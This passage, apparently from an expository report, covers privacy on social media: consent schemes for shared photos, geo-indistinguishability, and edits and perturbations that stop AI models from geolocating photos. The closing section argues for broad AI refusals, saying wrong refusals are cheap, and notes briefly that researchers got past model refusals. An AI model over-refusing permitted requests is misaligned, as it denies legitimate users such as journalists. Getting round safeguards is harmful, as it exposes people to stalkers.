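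Other designs settle disagreements by a rule. Suppose Ana and Ben want to post a picture that also shows Rosa. On a common scale, posting it is worth 3 to Ana, 2 to Ben and −4 to Rosa. A majority vote would allow the picture, and a veto would block it. Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009) proposed using the Clarke tax, a method from economics, in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*. Each person states a value, and the picture is posted if the total is positive. Anyone whose stated value changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the others' net loss from that change.

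Here the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the picture goes up. Without Ana's vote the total would be −2, so she pays 2 credits, and without Ben's it would be −1, so he pays 1. Rosa could block the picture by claiming a cost of 6, but she would then pay 5 credits to avoid a cost of 4. The tax therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate. But it relies on Rosa knowing how much the picture will harm her. If she sees only an unflattering photo, she will not account for the hospital visits it could help to reveal.

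In *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such and Criado (2016) instead estimated how much each person would concede in a given case. Their method matched participants' choices more often than existing methods did, which suggests that people compromise according to the situation rather than follow one fixed rule.

All these designs create work. If 200 friends each posted two pictures of someone a year, that person would get more than one request a day on average. Automatic rules would reduce the number, but people would have to set them up without knowing what future pictures would reveal.

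The platform must also identify the people it needs to ask. Ana can name her friends but not the stranger at the next table, and the platform would need a database of faces to find the stranger's account. From 2017, Facebook used face recognition to tell some users when they appeared in a photo without being tagged. In 2021, it announced that it would shut down the system, ending these alerts, and delete more than a billion people's face templates.

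One way round this is to detect bystanders without identifying them. *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks* (Hasan, Crandall and colleagues, 2020) describes software trained to do this from cues such as whether a person is posing. The software was right 93% of the time when human raters all agreed on who was a bystander, and 80% of the time when only two thirds agreed. A platform could blur bystanders by default, but this would not help friends who posed.

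Consent based on faces would also have given Rosa little protection. She appears in only two of Ana's seven pictures. Blocking the one with the green tray would have removed the link to the hospital, but she had no obvious reason to object to a picture of herself with a coffee.

### What leaving something out reveals

People who distrust these controls can share less, but what they leave out may also hint at their personality. Ferwerda, Schedl and Tkalcic (2016), in *Personality Traits and the Relationship with (Non-)Disclosure Behavior on Facebook*, asked 100 people which of 40 profile items they filled in, and compared the answers with their scores on a Big Five personality questionnaire. People who scored higher on openness were less likely to give their home town or address, for example, with correlations of about −0.25.

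The evidence is no stronger than chance would produce. Ferwerda and colleagues tested 40 items against five traits, making 200 correlations. About 10 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and they found 11. At the 10% level, which they also used, chance would produce 20, and they found 20. Their model's typical error for conscientiousness was 0.73 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 when everyone was given the average score in Skowron and colleagues' Instagram study.

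Human viewers may still draw conclusions when someone refuses to disclose something. In the experiments reported in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016), people judged those who withheld an answer as less trustworthy, and often preferred someone who admitted to bad behaviour. The experiments do not show that these judgements of character are accurate.

The evidence is much stronger when someone hides one part of a regular pattern. In *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018) studied an app that removed the part of each published route inside a circle around the user's home or office. The cut-off points lie on the edge of the circle, so several routes together can reveal its centre. They found that 95.1% of moderately active users were at risk of exposing a hidden location this way. The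 affected companies then changed their systems.

Instagram's map lets users hide up to three places, according to Make Tech Easier's *Use Instagram Map to Share Your Location with Friends*. The map shows a user's last location rather than a route, which gives viewers less information. But a friend who checks the map often could still guess roughly where someone lives if their location stops updating in the same neighbourhood every evening.

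## Hiding or blurring the information in a post

Someone who wants to post without revealing a location can delete the photo's coordinates, add noise to a reported position, or edit the picture so that software misreads it. Deleting the coordinates is free, but the picture itself still reveals as much as before. Noise gives some protection to a single report, but the protection weakens as reports from the same place accumulate. In tests published between September and November 2026, AI models placed as many as 26% of unedited photos within 1 km of where they were taken, and editing the pictures reduced that share to less than 5%. Some editing methods still left the city fairly easy to find.

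### Removing location metadata

Deleting the EXIF coordinates from a photo matters most when someone sends the original file, for example as an email attachment, because many platforms strip the data from public copies. Deleting them before uploading also keeps the platform from receiving them.

Removing a photo's metadata leaves the visible clues to its location. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photos and removed the metadata, leaving out any that showed famous landmarks or directly revealed the location. Gemini 3 Flash still placed 26% of them within 1 km of where they were taken. For those photos, 69% of its explanations mentioned signs and 66% mentioned small street fixtures. Its rougher guesses relied more on plants, climate and terrain, which are much harder to crop out.

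### Adding noise to a location

An app that lists nearby restaurants needs to know roughly where its user is, but not the exact address. Geo-indistinguishability is a formal privacy guarantee for this situation, which Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Geo-Indistinguishability*. The phone picks a random location z near the true location x and sends only z. The method meets the definition if, for every pair of possible true locations x and x′ and every z,

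P(z | x) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P(z | x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two locations and P is the probability (or probability density) of reporting z. A smaller ε means more privacy.

Suppose ε is ln 4 per 200 m. For two houses 200 m apart, the factor in the formula is 4, so no reported location is more than four times as likely to come from one house as from the other. The factor is 2 for houses 100 m apart, 16 for 400 m and about a million for 2 km. The app can therefore identify the part of the city the user is in, which it needs to suggest restaurants, but cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring streets.

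To achieve this, the phone draws z from the density

(ε²/2π)e^(−εd),

where d is now the distance between z and the true location. Moving the true location by 200 m changes its distance from any z by at most 200 m, so the density changes by at most a factor of e^(200ε), which is 4. In practice, the phone picks a random direction and then a random distance. There is more room further out, since a ring of radius r has circumference 2πr, so the distance has density ε²re^(−εr). Its average is 2/ε, or about 289 m, and one report in 20 lands more than 684 m away.

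Whether a factor of 4 is enough is debatable. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, converted such factors into an observer's chance of guessing correctly. If an observer thinks Ana is equally likely to be in either of two houses 200 m apart, one report can raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to as much as 80%. Keeping that chance to at most 60% would require a factor of 1.5. Reports would then land about 1 km from her true location on average, and 5% would land more than 2.3 km away. A weather forecast would still be useful with errors of that size, but a search for a nearby café would not.

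The guarantee also limits only what the reported location adds to what the observer already knows. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, the observer knows that a user is at an airport, but not which one. Even a very noisy location is enough to identify the city, and therefore usually the airport.

### Repeated reports from one home

If the phone draws new noise for every report, an observer can average the reports to reduce the error. The mean squared displacement is 6/ε². Half of that falls on each axis (north–south and east–west), so one report has a standard error of √3/ε, or about 250 m, per axis. Averaging n independent reports divides the error by √n, so 100 reports reduce it to about 25 m, which may be enough to pick out a house. A phone that reports from home ten times a day would supply 100 reports in ten days.

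The formal guarantee also weakens with each additional report. Andrés and colleagues showed that n independent reports together satisfy the definition only with nε in place of ε. For two houses 200 m apart, 100 reports raise the permitted factor from 4 to 4¹⁰⁰, which gives no protection.

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the user's home location once and send the same false location every time, so that averaging the reports doesn't reveal the true one. The app then has to recognise when the user is at home, and its restaurant suggestions there will always be off by the same amount.

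*Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015) describes a method that puts a "fence" around places such as home and work. The method treats all points inside the fence as the same point, so even thousands of reports reveal only the fenced area. The drawback is that the app cannot determine which side of the area the user is on. The fence should also not be centred on the house, because it would then have the same weakness as the circles that fitness apps drew around users' homes.

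The same paper addresses another weakness, which is that the same amount of noise protects people less where there are fewer places nearby. Moving a location by 289 m passes hundreds of homes and shops in central Paris, but may pass only one farm in the countryside. The researchers used public map data for 5,600 km² around Paris to add more noise in areas with fewer such places. This gives rural users more privacy than uniform noise does, but less useful results.

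Other remedies try to recover some of the usefulness lost to noise. One moves each noisy location to a popular place nearby, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy location and general data about where people go. On check-ins from Gowalla, Oya and colleagues found that this reduced the average displacement by 37% to 47%. The 95th-percentile displacement fell by only 10% to 21%, so occasional bad results remained. An app that finds nearby restaurants can also request results for a wider area and let the phone discard the distant ones. This uses more data, but according to Andrés and colleagues the increase is negligible in most cases.

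Oya and colleagues also compared this noise with two simpler kinds that had the same average displacement. At any useful level of privacy, the simpler kinds made the observer guess wrong more often on average, but they did not guarantee any protection in the worst case. A user who cares more about typical protection than about the guarantee may therefore be better off without geo-indistinguishability.

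The method doesn't suit most posts. A check-in that is off by 289 m gives the wrong café, which defeats its purpose, and a vaguer place name would usually work better. Adding noise to a location tag also doesn't hide a café's sign in the photo.

### Covering, replacing and adding objects

One way to protect a photo is to hide whatever reveals its location. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 172 of the Californian photos from Luo and colleagues. The model o3 named the right city for 29% of the unaltered photos, 25% when a white patch covered the top-ranked clue, and 24% when that clue was blurred.

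Covering details in a photo does little to hide where it was taken because models can use other clues. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a model recognised a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and still recognised it after the researchers removed the Tiffany & Co. shopfront it had relied on most. When the researchers instead added a plaque naming José Martí, the Cuban writer, the model changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida.

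GeoCloak automates this. It asks o3 to list the clues in a photo and picks one that is small and informative. An image generator then makes three versions of the photo, one with the clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading clue added. GeoCloak asks o3 to locate each version and keeps the one that moves o3's answer furthest. Always removing the clue left o3's city accuracy at 22%, compared with 15% for always replacing it and 13% for always adding a misleading one, so using false clues evidently protects better than only removing real ones. Choosing among the three versions gave 9%, but o3 was both the judge and the target, which favours this figure.

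Shi and colleagues extend the idea with GeoShift, which chooses its edits to suggest one false location. It looks for a place with a similar climate, terrain and building density, then changes about three details per photo to match. In a picture of a sailing ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, swapped the US flag for an Australian one and replaced the word "Berkeley" with "Sydney". It can also add a faint watermark naming the false location, but the watermark alone barely helped.

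GeoShift reduced the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of their true location from 17% to 2%. Removing location clues without adding new ones reduced it only to 11%.

### Regenerated scenes and adversarial perturbation

Shi and colleagues also asked an image generator to make the whole photo look as if it came from the false location, without planning which details to change. GPT-5-mini still placed 10% of the results within 1 km of the true location. This method changed the picture far more than GeoShift did and hid the location less well.

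Redrawing is more useful for hiding the country. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) redrew the houses, trees and plants in street views. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in naming the country fell from 92% to 52% with the researchers' own method and to 37% with a standard image generator, which altered the scene more freely. According to the paper's introduction, the researchers' method reduced country accuracy to 20%, but the results show that the standard generator produced that figure and that the lowest for their own method was 27%.

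An adversarial perturbation keeps the objects in a photo but makes small changes, hard for people to notice, that cause a model to misread the image. Older methods adjust individual pixels. Wang and colleagues' main defence uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The defence alters the diffusion model's compressed internal version of the photo, so the changes affect broad patterns in the picture. It adjusts these changes until GeoCLIP, a model that links pictures to coordinates, associates the photo with a distant place.

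The table shows the percentage of photos that each model located before and after protection. For GeoCloak, the columns give the share placed on the right street and in the right city. For the other two, they give the share placed within 1 km and within 25 km of the true location.

| Defence | Model | Street or 1 km (%) | City or 25 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak | GPT-5 | 13 → 3 | 32 → 9 |
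| GeoCloak | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 → 3 | 45 → 12 |
| GeoShift | GPT-5-mini | 17 → 2 | 48 → 9 |
| GeoShift | Gemini 3 Flash | 26 → 4 | 58 → 12 |
| Diffusion-based | GPT-5 | 19 → 2 | 59 → 33 |
| Diffusion-based | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 2 | 57 → 36 |
| Diffusion-based | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 3 | 61 → 46 |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the photos differ. All three defences greatly reduced precise hits, but with the diffusion-based one, a third to nearly half of the photos were still located to within 25 km. Wang and colleagues say their method consistently beat existing defences at that distance too, but in their results an older pixel-based method did better against Gemini (41%) and slightly better against GPT-5.

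GeoCloak was also less effective on ordinary street views. In a test on 600 street views from 60 cities, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at identifying the city from 67% to 26%. This may be because these scenes contain many weak clues instead of one strong one, so changing a single object leaves most of the evidence in place.

### How the pictures look afterwards

Xu and colleagues asked 20 people whether pictures looked natural. They said yes for 98% of the originals, 85% of GeoCloak's versions and 2% of those treated with a pixel-based perturbation. That perturbation had hidden the city where a photo was taken about as well as GeoCloak, so GeoCloak's main advantage is that people might be willing to post the pictures it alters.

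Shi and colleagues used PSNR, which measures in decibels how close the edited pixels are to the originals. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. GeoShift averaged 34 decibels, compared with 16 for redrawing the whole photo. In Wang and colleagues' study, three raters gave the diffusion-based versions more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the original. However, the method can garble small text.

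These scores measure whether a picture looks real, not whether it is true. A holiday photo with the wrong flag will confuse the friends it was meant for, and the same edit to a picture of a protest or a road accident would be a forgery. A convincing false address could also send a stalker to somebody else's home. Perturbations avoid these problems because they don't change what people see.

A defence that relies on an online model creates its own privacy risk. GeoCloak sends the unedited photo to OpenAI's o3, and the strongest version of GeoShift sends it to Google, which costs about 6 cents and takes about 36 seconds per photo. When Shi and colleagues planned the edits with a smaller model on their own equipment, Gemini 3 Flash placed 9% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 4% for the strongest version, and the pictures looked less like the originals. That version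 still used Google's image editor. The diffusion-based defence can run entirely on the user's own graphics card, but it takes about two minutes per photo.

### A shield against attribute inference

*Who Can See Through You?* uses adversarial perturbation to hide other private facts, including age, income, health and occupation. The method adjusts a photo's pixels until a chosen vision-language model declines to answer private questions about it but still answers harmless ones, so that features such as automatic tagging keep working. The researchers tested it on 522 everyday photos and three older models.

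| Model | Private questions answered (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77 → 24 | 95 → 91 |
| InstructBLIP | 94 → 14 | 97 → 95 |
| Otter | 93 → 25 | 93 → 89 |

The average PSNR was about 35, so the changes were slight. But these percentages count any answer, right or wrong, so they don't show how much accurate information the shield withheld. A model that always guessed "middle income" would have scored 100% before protection without revealing anything.

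A more serious limitation is that the shield works only against the model it was made for. When the researchers gave the Otter model pictures protected against BLIP2 or InstructBLIP, it answered about 93% of the private questions, the same as for unprotected pictures. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies do not provide for commercial models. It is therefore of little practical use to people who cannot know which model a stranger will run.

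### Whether the protection lasts

Platforms usually shrink and compress the photos people upload, which can wipe out subtle changes. GeoShift's edits survived compression, as expected, because they are ordinary visible objects. The share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km stayed at 2%, and the share within 25 km rose only from 9% to 10%. Xu and colleagues report no such test for GeoCloak, but its edits are of the same kind.

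It is less certain that the diffusion-based defence still works after a photo is altered. Shrinking and compression increased the average error, so Wang and colleagues conclude that they did not weaken the defence, but the share of photos placed within 1 km also rose, from 0% to 3% for GPT-5 and from 0% to 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. That test may have covered only 30 photos, since every percentage in it is a multiple of one thirtieth, and 10% would then be three photos. Software designed to remove perturbations weakened the defence more, reducing GPT-5's average error on protected photos from 194 km to 50 km.

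The location defences carry over to other models much better than the shield does. GeoCloak used only o3 while editing, yet seven other models also became much less accurate at identifying the city. But the teams tested these defences on GPT-5 and its contemporaries, or on slightly newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash. No team tested Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6.1 Sol, the top models in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. A stronger model might pick up details that the edits left untouched, or detect the edits themselves.

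Shi and colleagues examined the protected photos that a model still located precisely. In 65% of these failures, the model detected contradictions between the clues and discarded the false ones. In the other 35%, the photo contained something too distinctive for small edits to disguise.

An observer who knows about the defence can do somewhat better. When Shi and colleagues let GPT-5-mini name three candidate locations instead of one, at least one was within 25 km of the true location for 27% of the photos, up from 9%. Part of that rise comes from having three guesses, but someone searching for a person may be willing to check all three. Telling the model to ignore clues that seemed out of place helped less.

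If software protects several photos of the same place separately, one may point to Sydney and another to Lisbon, and the contradiction shows that someone has edited them. Shi and colleagues suggest using one false location for all of them, but have not tested it. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 three protected photos from the same area, it guessed the location to within 25 km in 44% of cases, compared with 27% for single protected photos. The paper mentions 50 sets of photos, but its percentages are consistent with only eight or nine sets.

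Editing a post doesn't change the copies that other people have already saved. If Ana posts a photo on Monday and replaces it with an edited version on Friday, anyone who saved the first one can still use it, and comparing the two would show which details she wanted to hide. A friend's unedited picture of the same afternoon could also reveal those details. Models also improve, so an edit that works against today's software may not work in two years.

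### Refusals by AI models

The companies that run AI models can also protect people by having their models give only a rough location for a photo or refuse to locate it. This covers old photos as well as new ones and requires nothing from the person who posted them. Models vary widely in how often they do this. GPT-4o and o3 often gave no answer in the earlier geolocation tests, but other models answered most requests. When Wang and colleagues tried unedited photos from the Californian collection, GPT-4.1 gave a usable answer for 80% of one group and 90% of another. Qwen3-VL Plus did so for at least 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for all of them.

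Some of the missing answers may be failures rather than refusals. The same study's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't measure how often those models normally refuse, because the researchers took steps to get answers from them. Their success shows that a determined user can get past a refusal.

As a compromise, a model can name the city but not the street, though the city alone may be all a scammer needs. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mendes and colleagues on controlling how precisely a model reveals a location. It is hard to measure how often models withhold detail in this way, because a model that answers "San Diego" may be withholding a more precise location or may be unable to find one.

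The hardest part is deciding whom to refuse. A tourist who has forgotten where a holiday photo was taken and a stalker who has saved someone's post may send the same picture with the same question. The model cannot check a user's claim that the photo is theirs. A face, a front door or a series of pictures of one person might be a warning sign, but all three are common in people's own albums. Stalkers are presumably a tiny minority of those who ask, so most people blocked by a filter would be innocent.

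A wrong refusal does much less harm than a wrong accusation, so a company can tolerate many wrong refusals. It could also decide how much to reveal based on the picture instead of guessing at the user's motives. The model could identify a cathedral exactly but name only the city for a house or a private person in the street. A tourist would usually still get a useful answer, and a stalker would not get the address. Such a rule would also hinder journalists checking videos and investigators looking for missing children. These users might need a separate service that checks their identity and records each search.

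None of these rules helps against models that people run on their own computers, where no company can see the request.
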